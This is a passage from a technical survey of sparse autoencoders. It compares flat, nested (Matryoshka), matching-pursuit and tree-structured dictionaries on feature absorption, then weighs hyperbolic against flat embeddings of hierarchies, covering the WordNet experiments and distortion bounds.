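- C is active on at most 50% of P's texts.
- P is at least five times as common among C's texts as in the whole collection, a ratio known as lift.

Suppose that in a million texts, an animal latent fires 40,000 times, a bird latent 10,000 times and an owl latent 1,000 times. A fourth latent fires on 900,000 texts of all kinds.

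| Possible arrow | Texts where both fire | Share of child's texts (lower bound) | Share of parent's texts | Lift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal → bird | 9,500 | 95% (94.6%) | 23.8% | 23.8 | keep |
| bird → owl | 920 | 92% (90.2%) | 9.2% | 92 | keep |
| animal → owl | 900 | 90% (88.0%) | 2.3% | 22.5 | passes, but redundant |
| common latent → owl | 900 | 90% (88.0%) | 0.1% | 1 | reject |

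The last step removes redundant arrows, here the one from animal to owl, which leaves the chain animal → bird → owl. In the largest Gemini SAE, this step reduced the number of arrows from 154,316 to 114,762. The remaining chains include food → potatoes → hash browns and music → jazz → John Coltrane.

Absorption would spoil this method. If the bird latent fired on only 100 of the 1,000 owl texts, the arrow from bird to owl would fail the 70% test, but the arrow from animal to owl would pass. The tree would then show owls and birds as siblings. Milder absorption would leave the tree intact, but a parent could miss up to 30% of a child's texts without the tree showing it.

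Other researchers use different thresholds. *CFM* (2026), which extracts concepts from images, weights each case by how strongly the child fires and uses a threshold of 75%, the lowest at which inspection found no spurious children. Grandien and colleagues use the same weighting with a threshold of 90%, and also remove very rare latents, tiny fragments of the graph and latents with implausibly many children. They obtained a graph of about 2,120 latents from a flat SAE with 6,144 latents, trained on an image model. Only about 80 latents in the graph were below the second level. A flat dictionary can yield a sensible hierarchy after training, but this one was shallow and left out about two-thirds of the latents.

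Two latents can fire together without representing a parent concept and its child. The food hierarchy in the Gemini SAE includes a latent for the "Percent Daily Value" notice on nutrition labels, which is associated with food but isn't a kind of food. Cao and colleagues examined the ten latents whose firings most often coincided with a supposed parent's, and found that their directions were largely unrelated to the parent's. They therefore add a test based on reconstruction, which rejects such pairs.

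The idea of extracting a hierarchy this way predates the atomic theory. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) describes "feature families", in which a broad parent latent fires alongside several narrower children that rarely fire with one another. The same four researchers give the details in a companion paper, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, then linked latents that fired together, kept the strongest links that formed no loops, and pointed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one.

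This procedure returns a tree for any data, so a tree is not evidence of hierarchy. How often latents fire together is better evidence. In astronomy, a parent typically fired with its children 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with each other. In machine learning the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, and in both fields it was lowest in the largest SAE. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe accurately.

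### From embeddings to activations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that summarise a whole text or image in one vector, whereas researchers measured absorption in a language model's activations for single tokens. A vector made for search may keep general and specific topics equally accessible because people search for both, but a language model partway through a sentence may not have to. Peng and colleagues describe testing their predictions on these internal activations as a natural next step.

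Peng and colleagues expect the theory to carry over. In SAEs that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, latents for San Francisco landmarks have similar directions, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a shared "San Francisco" atom mixed into each. They predict that such mixtures will separate once an SAE can use enough latents at once. In their own Gemini SAEs, the median cosine similarity between latents for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, although the number of latents the SAE could use at once also doubled.

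Researchers can believe in atoms without endorsing ordinary SAEs. In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) also look for fundamental units, but they consider SAE features too unstable and too unreliable at reconstruction to qualify. They define atoms using a corrected measure of the angles between vectors instead of the usual one.

The most direct challenge to the flat dictionary is still the first-letter experiment. A defender can answer that all the SAEs in that experiment were too small or too sparse. To support this, someone would have to train a larger, less sparse SAE on the same activations and find a "starts with S" latent that fires on "short".

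## The case for building the tree into a linear dictionary

Some researchers would rather change how an SAE trains than wait for one large enough to learn the parent features without such changes. They keep the decoder's sum, so the activation for an owl token is still a bird vector plus an owl vector, but they add a rule that penalizes or prevents absorption. For example, the bird latent may have to reconstruct activations without the owl latent, or the owl latent may be allowed to fire only when the bird latent does.

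### Making the first latents work alone

In an ordinary SAE, the order of the latents means nothing. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use the order to separate general concepts from specific ones. Their design, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each consisting of the first m latents on the full list. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activation without any of the later latents, and the loss adds up their errors:

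loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α·L_aux

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes. L_aux, weighted by α, is a standard auxiliary loss that discourages latents from becoming permanently inactive.

The bird example needs only two latents and two nested dictionaries, one containing the first latent and the other containing both. As before, p and c are perpendicular and have length 1, and a quarter of bird tokens are about owls.

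| | Separate vectors: p, then c | Absorbed vectors: p, then (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on an owl token, first latent only | 1 | 2 |
| Error on an owl token, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Error on a plain bird token | 0 | 0 |
| Average loss per bird token | 0.25 | 0.5 |

On an owl token, the first of two separate vectors' latents reconstructs p and leaves only c unexplained. If the vectors are absorbed, the first latent does not fire, so the smaller dictionary reconstructs none of the activation. An ordinary SAE has no smaller dictionary, so both options have the same reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty favours absorption. The Matryoshka loss includes the smaller dictionary's error, which favours separate vectors, though a strong enough sparsity penalty could still outweigh this advantage.

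The smaller dictionary is also a narrow SAE, so hedging can lower its loss. In this example, mixing about 0.16 of c into the bird vector for every 1 of p lowers the average loss from 0.25 to about 0.21, because the first latent then captures a little of c in every owl. If bird has several children, each child's latent must cancel its siblings' share of that mixture, so the sibling vectors point slightly away from one another.

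Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with a known tree. An ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing and its vectors closely matched the true ones. They then tested SAEs on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for both names and a general latent that still fired on them.

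The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, and the smallest of the five nested dictionaries had 2,048. The closest comparison is with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter test | 0.05 | 0.49 |
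| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

The two SAEs had the same width, sparsity and decoder equation, and trained on the same data in the same order. This is strong evidence that the training objective causes most of the absorption in the first-letter test. Changing the objective lowered explained variance by two percentage points and increased training time by about 50%. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, its predictions worsened about equally with either SAE, at least at higher values of L0.

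Matryoshka SAEs also did better at removing one concept while leaving others alone. In one test, the researchers trained a profession classifier on biased data in which, for instance, every nurse was a woman. They then switched off the latents for gender and checked whether the classifier got better at recognising professions. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

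However, the latents are ordered only roughly by generality. A latent comes early if it removes a lot of squared error, which depends on how often and how strongly its concept occurs. A common concept like "dog" could therefore come before a rarer but more general one like "invertebrate". The design also doesn't record which early latent is the parent of which later one, so a researcher still has to work out the tree afterwards. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

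### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once from the same activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that picks latents in sequence:

1. Start with a remainder equal to the activation, after subtracting a constant vector.
2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every vector in the dictionary, and choose the latent with the largest result.
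3. Use that dot product as the latent's value, and subtract the value times the latent's vector from the remainder.
4. Repeat until the remainder is small enough or the encoder reaches a set number of steps.

Suppose an owl token has the activation 2p + c. Its dot product is 2 with the bird vector p and 1 with the owl vector c, so the encoder picks bird and gives it a value of 2, which leaves c. On the next step the dot products are 0 and 1, so the encoder picks owl and nothing remains. The decoder adds the two vectors as usual.

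Each step leaves a remainder at right angles to the vector it has just used. If that vector is d, with length 1, and the remainder was r, then

d·(r − (d·r)d) = d·r − (d·r)(d·d) = 0

The next latent therefore explains something that the last one could not. Costa and colleagues wanted this property because they expect a parent's vector to be at right angles to its children's, while siblings such as owl and robin may overlap. The remainder is guaranteed to be at right angles only to the most recent latent, but in practice it was nearly at right angles to all the earlier ones too.

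They tested the design on artificial data with 20 concepts: 11 at the top level, three of which had three children each. When siblings didn't overlap, or overlapped moderately (a correlation of 0.3), matching pursuit recovered every vector. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption but made siblings point away from one another, as the hedging argument predicts. At a correlation of 0.9, every design did badly.

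Matching pursuit had an advantage in this comparison. The researchers held the other SAEs to an average of 1.36 active latents, the true number, but let matching pursuit continue until the remainder was shorter than 0.05. Merging two concepts into one vector would therefore have helped it much less.

On activations from four image models, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. Using more latents than in training also lowers its error or leaves it unchanged, whereas doing so can raise a TopK SAE's error. The same pattern appeared in a small test on a language model with only about a million parameters. Neither experiment had labelled parents and children, so good reconstruction was not evidence that the SAE had found a hierarchy.

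Cao and colleagues later ran the first-letter tests on matching pursuit, and it did badly. They trained several types of SAE on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 latents. The TopK, Matryoshka and tree-structured versions had L0 values from 32 to 80. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best, but it had clearly more absorption and splitting than plain TopK, and its latents were harder to interpret.

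The algorithm may explain this. Suppose the dictionary contains the bird vector p and a combined vector (2p + c)/√5. On the owl token 2p + c, the combined vector's dot product is √5, or about 2.24, while the bird vector's is 2. The encoder therefore picks the combined latent, which leaves nothing to encode, so the bird latent doesn't fire. On a plain bird token, the encoder still picks the bird vector. This absorbed dictionary rebuilds both tokens perfectly in one step, and the rule about right angles doesn't count against it because the encoder never takes a second step.

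A combined vector fits less well when the strengths of the bird and owl parts vary independently, as they did in the artificial data. In the GPT-2 tests, Cao and colleagues capped the number of latents that matching pursuit could use, so merging concepts into one latent left room for another. These two differences could explain the conflict, although nobody has varied them separately. Costa and colleagues describe the design as a tool for one kind of structure, not as a generally better SAE, and warn that a greedy algorithm can make choices that are poor overall.

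### Letting a child fire only with its parent

Neither of these designs names a bird latent as the owl latent's parent. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, make the link part of the network. Their hierarchical SAE has an ordinary TopK dictionary of general concepts, and each general latent has its own small dictionary of children. The reconstruction is

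x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx))

where the sum runs over the general latents that fire. For each one, zⱼ is its value and dⱼ its vector. The matrix Vⱼ compresses the activation to a few dimensions, SAEⱼ picks a single child there, and Uⱼ maps the result back to full size.

On an owl token, the bird latent fires and adds its vector. The bird latent's small dictionary then runs, selects owl from among the birds, and adds the part specific to owls. If the bird latent doesn't fire, its small dictionary never runs, so the owl latent can't fire in its place. Park and colleagues, whose account inspired the design, likewise describe a specific concept's vector as its parent's vector plus a further part.

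The main loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1·‖x − x̂_general‖²

where x̂_general is the reconstruction from the general latents alone. Without the second term, a general latent could act as a mere switch for its children. The term works like the smaller dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE, but with a tenth of the weight. Muchane and colleagues also add a small sparsity penalty and a penalty on overlap between each general latent's encoder vector and the other latents' decoder vectors. The overlap penalty kept the share of latents that never fired well below 1%.

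The design takes little compute because the SAE only has to evaluate the children of general latents that fire. It has about 16,000 general latents with 16 children each, or over 250,000 children in total. Only 32 general latents fire on each token, so the SAE has to evaluate just 512 children per token.

Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations much better than a TopK SAE with the same number of general latents. With 64 children per parent, it matched a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. But some of this improvement must come from using more latents. Both SAEs used 32 latents from the main dictionary, but the hierarchical one could add a child for each, giving it up to 64 in total.

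The learned families often make sense. One general latent for marriage has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, and it also fires on the Hindi and Serbian words for wedding. Another, for the Bay Area, has a child for Stanford. In the first-letter test, absorption increased more slowly with width than in standard SAEs.

The researchers also looked for duplicate latents, such as separate ones for a French and an English full stop. They translated 1,000 English passages into three languages and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. On average, English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE, an improvement on 3.1 in the standard one, but more than half still changed with the language.

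*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adapts this architecture for image classifiers that base their predictions on named concepts, and allows several children per parent to fire at once. The adapted version found ingredients such as apples, and then varieties such as red apples, in artificial kitchen scenes with only coarse labels. The classifier's detectors for these two levels averaged 0.80 and 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages include only discovered concepts that matched a known one with a score above 0.7, so they don't show how many of the discovered concepts were meaningless.

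In Tree SAE, the design by Cao and colleagues, the children draw on the same full activation as their parents and can have children of their own. The latents belong to two or four levels. If owl is a child of bird, its value is

f*_owl(x) = f_owl(x) if f*_bird(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

This gate stops the owl latent from firing alone, but it leaves a loophole. The bird latent could fire at a trivial value such as 0.01, which opens the gate, and the owl latent could then supply both parts of the activation. To prevent this, the loss includes the reconstruction error at every level:

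loss = Σₗ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖²

where x̂ₗ is the contribution from the latents at level l. On the owl token p + c, a bird latent firing at 0.01 leaves a first-level error of about 1.98. If it fires at full strength, the error is 1. The gate and the loss therefore do different jobs: the gate makes the parent fire, and the loss makes its firing count.

In the GPT-2 tests, Tree SAE did about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, and both did much better than plain TopK. Tree SAE also reconstructed activations more accurately than either, so the extra constraints did not obviously hurt reconstruction. With about 6,000 latents, it had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka, while at about 49,000 the two were similar. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that each covered a different part of the parent concept.

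The gate ensures that a child never fires without its parent, but not that the parent is a more general concept. Cao and colleagues found a Tree SAE latent that fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired at low values whenever another latent fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". Their reconstruction test is meant to catch such pairs.

### Learning which latent is the parent

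A design with explicit parents needs a way to choose each latent's parent. Muchane and colleagues avoid this problem by attaching the small dictionaries before training and letting training determine what both levels represent. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets latents change parents during training.

They train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Every latent outside the smallest SAE can have a parent in the next smaller one, so the latents form many trees. After every 5,000 training steps, each latent switches to the parent whose encoder vector is most similar to its own. The 20% with the weakest matches have no parent, since some concepts may not belong to any tree.

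Two mechanisms tie parents to their children. The first adds a penalty for any difference between what the parent contributes to the reconstruction and what its children contribute together:

0.01 · ‖f_parent(x) − Σ f_child(x)‖²

The second replaces a random 5% of parents with the sum of their children when the smaller SAE reconstructs an activation. If the children are a poor substitute, the reconstruction gets worse and training adjusts the latents.

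Each of the four SAEs has to reconstruct the whole activation by itself, so children replace their parent instead of adding to it. If the smallest SAE has a bird latent that contributes p, its child for owls in the next SAE might contribute p + c. This is the combined vector from the absorption example, but here the coarser SAE still has the bird latent. The penalty on such a token is 0.01 × ‖c‖², which is 0.01 here because ‖c‖ = 1. The penalty is above zero whenever the child is more specific than its parent, which helps explain why Luo and colleagues found that too large a penalty harms reconstruction.

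They tested the forest mainly on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained four independent SAEs of the same sizes and linked their latents afterwards by the same similarity rule. The middle columns below show how often a parent fired when its child did:

| Model and layer | Learned forest | Links added afterwards | Variance explained (forest / independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 75.2% | 65.1% | 75.9% / 75.9% |
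| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 76.9% | 66.2% | 71.3% / 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 80.0% | 72.9% | 72.9% / 72.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 34.7% | 30.9% | 98.8% / 98.8% |

Training the links worked better than adding them later and barely worsened reconstruction. But even in Gemma, a child fired without its parent at least a fifth of the time, and in Qwen about two-thirds of the time. Luo and colleagues can't tell whether the method caused this or some activations aren't hierarchical. The comparison may also underestimate the flat dictionary, because it linked latents with similar encoder vectors, whereas Peng and colleagues search directly for latents that fire together.

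Luo and colleagues tested which mechanism mattered by predicting that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, then counting the wrong predictions per token. The independent SAEs had 36.1 errors and the full design had 21.3. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, since removing it raised the count to 29.7, while removing the random replacement raised it only to 22.2.

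A language model judged more of the forest's links to be genuine relations between a general and a specific concept. One tree starts with a latent for time in general. Its children cover days and longer periods, and the latent for days has children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of a day.

Absorption fell too, though Luo and colleagues weren't trying to reduce it. In the largest SAE, it was 0.078, compared with 0.156 in the independent SAE of the same size. In the smallest, it was slightly higher than in the independent one. It's unclear why absorption improved, because the test measures absorption between latents in a single SAE, while the parent–child penalty only connects latents in neighbouring SAEs. These values aren't comparable with Bussmann and colleagues' 0.05, because they come from a different version of the absorption measure and a different layer.

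Choosing parents is riskier in Tree SAE, because a child of a parent that rarely fires has few chances to learn. Cao and colleagues therefore move latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens. They add up the reconstruction error on the tokens where each parent fires, and give each child to the parent with the most error per child, counting the one being placed. Suppose bird has a total error of 90, fish has 40, and there are four children to place. The first two go to bird (90 per child, then 45), the third to fish (40), and the fourth to bird (30).

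It is unclear how well moving the latents works. Cao and colleagues list a high number of dead latents, ones that have stopped firing, as a limitation of Tree SAE. But in one of their runs, with four levels and an L0 of 32, moving the latents brought the share of dead ones close to zero at every level, compared with 8% at the third level without the moves.

The auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave, probably explains the difference. The run with few dead latents applied it at every level. The main experiments applied it only at the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Halfway through training, the researchers also detach any latents that are still dead and let them fire without a parent, so part of a finished Tree SAE can be a flat list.

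### Changing the rules but not the space

The five designs treat the bird and owl latents differently, but every decoder still adds vectors in ordinary flat space:

| Design | Does the owl latent have a named parent? | Can it fire while the bird latent is silent? | What it should contribute on an owl token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | No | Yes | The owl part, c |
| Matching pursuit | No | Yes | The owl part, if the encoder picks bird first |
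| Muchane and colleagues | Yes, set before training | No | The owl part |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes, chosen during training | Yes | The bird and owl parts together |
| Tree SAE | Yes, chosen during training | No | The owl part |

The hierarchy comes from constraints on which latents may fire and what each group of latents must reconstruct during training. Distances between vectors play almost no role. Luo and colleagues choose parents by the similarity of encoder vectors, but they got nearly the same results when they instead used how often latents fired together.

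Matryoshka training removed about 90% of the absorption in the Gemma test without any change to the decoder, so supporters of linear trees have a good answer to the claim that absorption calls for a new geometry. None of these experiments included a dictionary with a curved decoder. One might do as well or better, but it would need some other benefit to justify its extra complexity.

The case against the flat dictionary is weaker. Bussmann and colleagues' result shows that nesting helps at the same width and sparsity, but defenders of the flat dictionary recommend more latents and a looser sparsity limit. Most of the evidence also comes from researchers testing their own design against older ones. The GPT-2 comparison is an exception, but it was run by the designers of Tree SAE. Grandien and colleagues' results on image models showed that a built-in hierarchy doesn't always prevent absorption.

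Imposing a tree also requires choosing its shape in advance. Muchane and colleagues' SAEs have two levels, Luo and colleagues' have four, and Tree SAEs have two or four, although some branches of a real hierarchy are much deeper than others. In designs that name parents, each latent can have only one, so putting dog under both "mammal" and "pet" requires a second dog latent. Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs avoid this restriction because, like a flat dictionary, they leave parents to be identified after training.

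## The case for hyperbolic space, and the argument from distortion

Linear tree designs change how a dictionary trains but keep ordinary flat space, which supporters of hyperbolic space consider poorly suited to trees. Their best-known argument is about distortion. Hyperbolic space can reproduce the distances in any tree almost perfectly with two dimensions, while flat space can't do this for most trees, however many dimensions it has. Both claims are true, but their importance depends on how many dimensions are available, and language models have hundreds or thousands.

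### Why trees fit in hyperbolic space

The number of nodes at each level of a branching tree grows quickly. If the root has three children and every other node has two, level 20 contains about 1.6 million nodes. Suppose we draw this tree by placing each level on a circle whose radius equals the level's number. On a flat plane, the circle for level 20 has a circumference of about 126 units, which leaves less than 0.0001 units per node. On the standard hyperbolic plane, the same circle has a circumference of about 1.5 billion units, which leaves about 970 units per node.

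Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, made this argument popular in machine learning. They used the Poincaré ball, which represents hyperbolic space as the inside of a ball of radius 1. The distance between two points u and v is

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

where ‖u‖ is the ordinary distance from the centre to u, and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The two factors in the denominator approach zero near the edge of the ball, so distances there become very large. The edge itself is infinitely far away.

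For example, take two points that are both 0.9 from the centre, in directions at right angles. Then ‖u − v‖² is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and each factor in the denominator is 0.19. The distance is arcosh(90.75), or about 5.20. A point at radius r is ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) from the centre, which is 2.94 here, so a path through the centre has length 5.89. The direct path is 0.88 times as long. The ratio rises as the points move outwards:

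| Radius of both points | Direct distance | Distance through the centre | Ratio | Ratio in flat space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 9.89 | 10.59 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 0.999 | 14.51 | 15.20 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The direct path saves only about 0.69 units in each row, which matters less as the paths get longer. In a tree the ratio is exactly 1, because the only path from bird to mammal goes through animal. If animal is at the centre of the ball and bird and mammal are far out, the shortest path between bird and mammal bends inwards and passes close to animal. In flat space, moving the points outwards increases all the distances by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

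De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* that this works even when the angle between the points is very small. But the points then have to be much farther from the centre. At an angle of 10 degrees, the direct path is up to 4.9 units shorter than the path through the centre, so the path through the centre must be about 49 units long before the ratio reaches 0.9.

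### The WordNet experiment

Nickel and Kiela tested the idea on the 82,115 nouns in WordNet. They used 743,241 pairs of a noun and one of its more general concepts, including distant pairs such as owl and animal. Training moved the nouns in each pair closer together than randomly chosen unrelated nouns. For comparison, they also trained flat embeddings with the same loss, using squared distance.

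They then checked whether each noun was closer to its more general concepts than to unrelated nouns. Suppose the nouns nearest to owl are bird, fish and animal, in that order. Bird ranks first, and animal ranks second because fish is the only unrelated noun closer to owl, so the mean rank is 1.5. A second measure, mean average precision (MAP), runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct nouns come earlier in the list.

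With five dimensions, the hyperbolic embedding had a MAP of 0.823 and a mean rank of 4.9. The flat embedding did far worse even with 200 dimensions. Its MAP was 0.168 and its mean rank was 1,157. The hyperbolic embedding also did better at predicting links that the researchers had left out of training. At 200 dimensions, its MAP on this task was 0.855, compared with 0.490 for the flat embedding.

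The hyperbolic embeddings also tended to place general nouns near the centre and specific ones near the edge, although the training data didn't specify which noun in a pair was the parent. Nickel and Kiela used this to score to what extent one noun is a kind of another. Their scores correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings, compared with 0.39 for flat embeddings.

Results in the same paper suggest that more dimensions might close the gap. On a network of astrophysicists who had written papers together, the hyperbolic embedding reached a MAP of 0.703 with 10 dimensions, compared with 0.376 for the flat one. With 100 dimensions, the scores were 0.990 and 0.989.

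The smallest embedding in Nickel and Kiela's results for the WordNet noun hierarchy had five dimensions, and their two-dimensional picture covered only mammals. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate this result. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, says their two-dimensional hyperbolic embedding beat a 200-dimensional flat one on the noun hierarchy.

### A tree in two dimensions, and its price

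De Sa and colleagues did get a nearly perfect result with two dimensions. They built on an earlier method by Rik Sarkar, which calculates where each node should go and needs no training:

1. Put the root at the centre of the disc and space its children evenly on a circle around it. The hyperbolic radius of the circle is a chosen edge length, τ.
2. Pick a node whose children still need a place. Reflect the whole disc so that this node moves to the centre, which leaves all hyperbolic distances unchanged.
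3. Space the node's children evenly on a circle of radius τ around it, leaving a gap in the direction of its parent.
4. Reflect the disc back, and repeat for the remaining nodes.

Every child ends up exactly τ from its parent. A larger τ makes the distances between more distant nodes more accurate too, because paths between branches pass closer to the shared ancestor. To keep the distortion below 1 + ε, it is enough to choose

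τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(2D/π)

where D is the largest number of neighbours that any node has.

This approach had a MAP of 0.989 on WordNet's nouns. De Sa and colleagues used a connected part of the hierarchy with 74,374 nouns and 75,834 links. A tree with that many nouns would have 1,461 fewer links, so they had to leave some out, which helps explain why the score wasn't perfect.

This construction needs high numerical precision. If no node has more than 10 neighbours and the distortion must stay below 1.1, τ is about 41. Even the root's children are then about 41 units from the centre, which puts them only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ from the edge of the disc. Ordinary 64-bit numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a computer would round these points to the edge, where distances are infinite. For WordNet, De Sa and colleagues needed almost 500 bits per coordinate in two dimensions, but could reduce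 this to 32 bits by using 10 dimensions.

Other coordinate systems for hyperbolic space don't remove this cost. The volume of a hyperbolic ball grows exponentially with its radius, so the number of points that a computer must tell apart does too. The bits needed therefore grow in proportion to the largest distance, while in flat space they grow only with its logarithm. De Sa and colleagues prove that, for some trees, any embedding in the hyperbolic plane needs on the order of

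(ℓ/ε) · log D

bits, where ℓ is the length of the longest path. A wide, shallow tree needs little precision, but a tree with long chains needs a lot. Adding dimensions helps when a node has many children, because there is more room around it, but does little for long chains.

Training hyperbolic embeddings can be difficult for similar reasons. Patil and colleagues warn that calculations can overflow or give undefined values when points get too close to the edge. *Hyperbolic Geometry and LLMs* (2025), a tutorial page by researchers who favour the approach, lists numerical instability as an obstacle to using it at scale. *Weighted Embeddings for Low-Dimensional Graph Representation* (2024) adds that hyperbolic embeddings are harder to reason about, and that hierarchies can be embedded well in flat space.

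### Running the comparison again

Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, repeated the WordNet experiment with Nickel and Kiela's own code. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type of embedding and trained for 1,500 passes through the data. The hyperbolic results were similar to the original ones, but the flat results were completely different:

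| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat MAP, original | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 0.162 | 0.168 |
| Flat MAP, re-run | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.112 | 0.889 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| Hyperbolic MAP, re-run | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.893 |
| Flat mean rank, re-run | 3,646 | 1,455 | 244 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hyperbolic mean rank, re-run | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

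With 50 dimensions, the two types of embedding had nearly the same MAP, and the flat embedding had a better mean rank. With 100 or more, the flat embedding was better on both measures. Three runs from different random starting points gave almost identical scores at 50 dimensions, so chance doesn't explain the result.

Nickel and Kiela said that regularisation, an extra restriction on training, had hurt their flat embeddings. Bansal and Benton suspect that it kept the points inside a ball of radius 1, a limit that the Poincaré ball needs but flat space doesn't. When Bansal and Benton imposed this limit on 100-dimensional flat embeddings, MAP fell to about 0.12, close to the 0.162 that Nickel and Kiela had originally reported. MAP rose to 0.383 with a radius of 2 and to 0.923 with a radius of 5, which was as good as having no limit. Nickel and Kiela haven't confirmed this explanation.

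The training loss suggests why a small ball would be so harmful. The loss weights nouns by e^(−d), and in the flat version, d is the squared distance. In a ball of radius 1, d can't exceed 4, so the nearest possible noun can get at most 55 times the weight of the farthest, and training can't decisively separate unrelated nouns. The hyperbolic version avoids this limit because distances inside the Poincaré ball are unbounded.

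The re-run leaves two of the original findings intact. Hyperbolic embeddings are still far better with 20 dimensions or fewer. They may also be better at predicting missing links, which Bansal and Benton couldn't test because the code for that experiment wasn't available. A geometry suited to trees might help a model learn a hierarchy from incomplete data, even if flat space can represent the complete tree.

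The original comparison had influenced other researchers before it was re-run. For example, *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2018) also reported that flat embeddings were much worse than hyperbolic ones at reconstructing WordNet. Patil and colleagues still cited the comparison with 200-dimensional flat embeddings in 2025.

### How much flat space must distort a tree

WordNet scores depend on which nouns are closest, while the distortion argument is about the distances themselves. An embedding can get the closest nouns right and still get the distances badly wrong. When De Sa and colleagues embedded a family tree of mosses with 344 nodes, the best flat embedding had a perfect MAP, but its distances were wrong by 75% on average. The two-dimensional hyperbolic embedding also had a perfect MAP, with an average error of 0.6%. Some of the flat error may only reflect the choice of scale, because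 multiplying all the distances by the same number changes the average error but not the distortion.

How much distortion a flat embedding needs depends on whether the number of dimensions is fixed. A star, which is a tree with one central node and k leaves, shows why. Choose the scale so that no distance shrinks and none is stretched by more than the distortion D. The leaves are two steps apart in the tree, so they must be at least 2 apart in space, and each can be at most D from the centre. Balls of radius 1 around the leaves therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius D + 1. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

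D ≥ k^(1/d) − 1

With 10,000 leaves, the distortion is at least 99 in two dimensions, 5.3 in five, and 1.5 in ten. From 14 dimensions upwards, the bound is below 1, so every embedding satisfies it.

In high dimensions, a star is easy to embed. If the central node is at the origin and each leaf is one unit along its own axis, the leaves are √2 apart when they should be 2 apart, so the distortion is √2 however many leaves there are. Trees that branch repeatedly are harder. *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) credits Jean Bourgain with proving that a complete binary tree with k levels needs distortion on the order of √(log k), even with unlimited dimensions. According to the survey *Finite metric spaces*, Jiří Matoušek later proved that no tree with as many nodes needs much more distortion.

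The main results for a tree with n nodes are:

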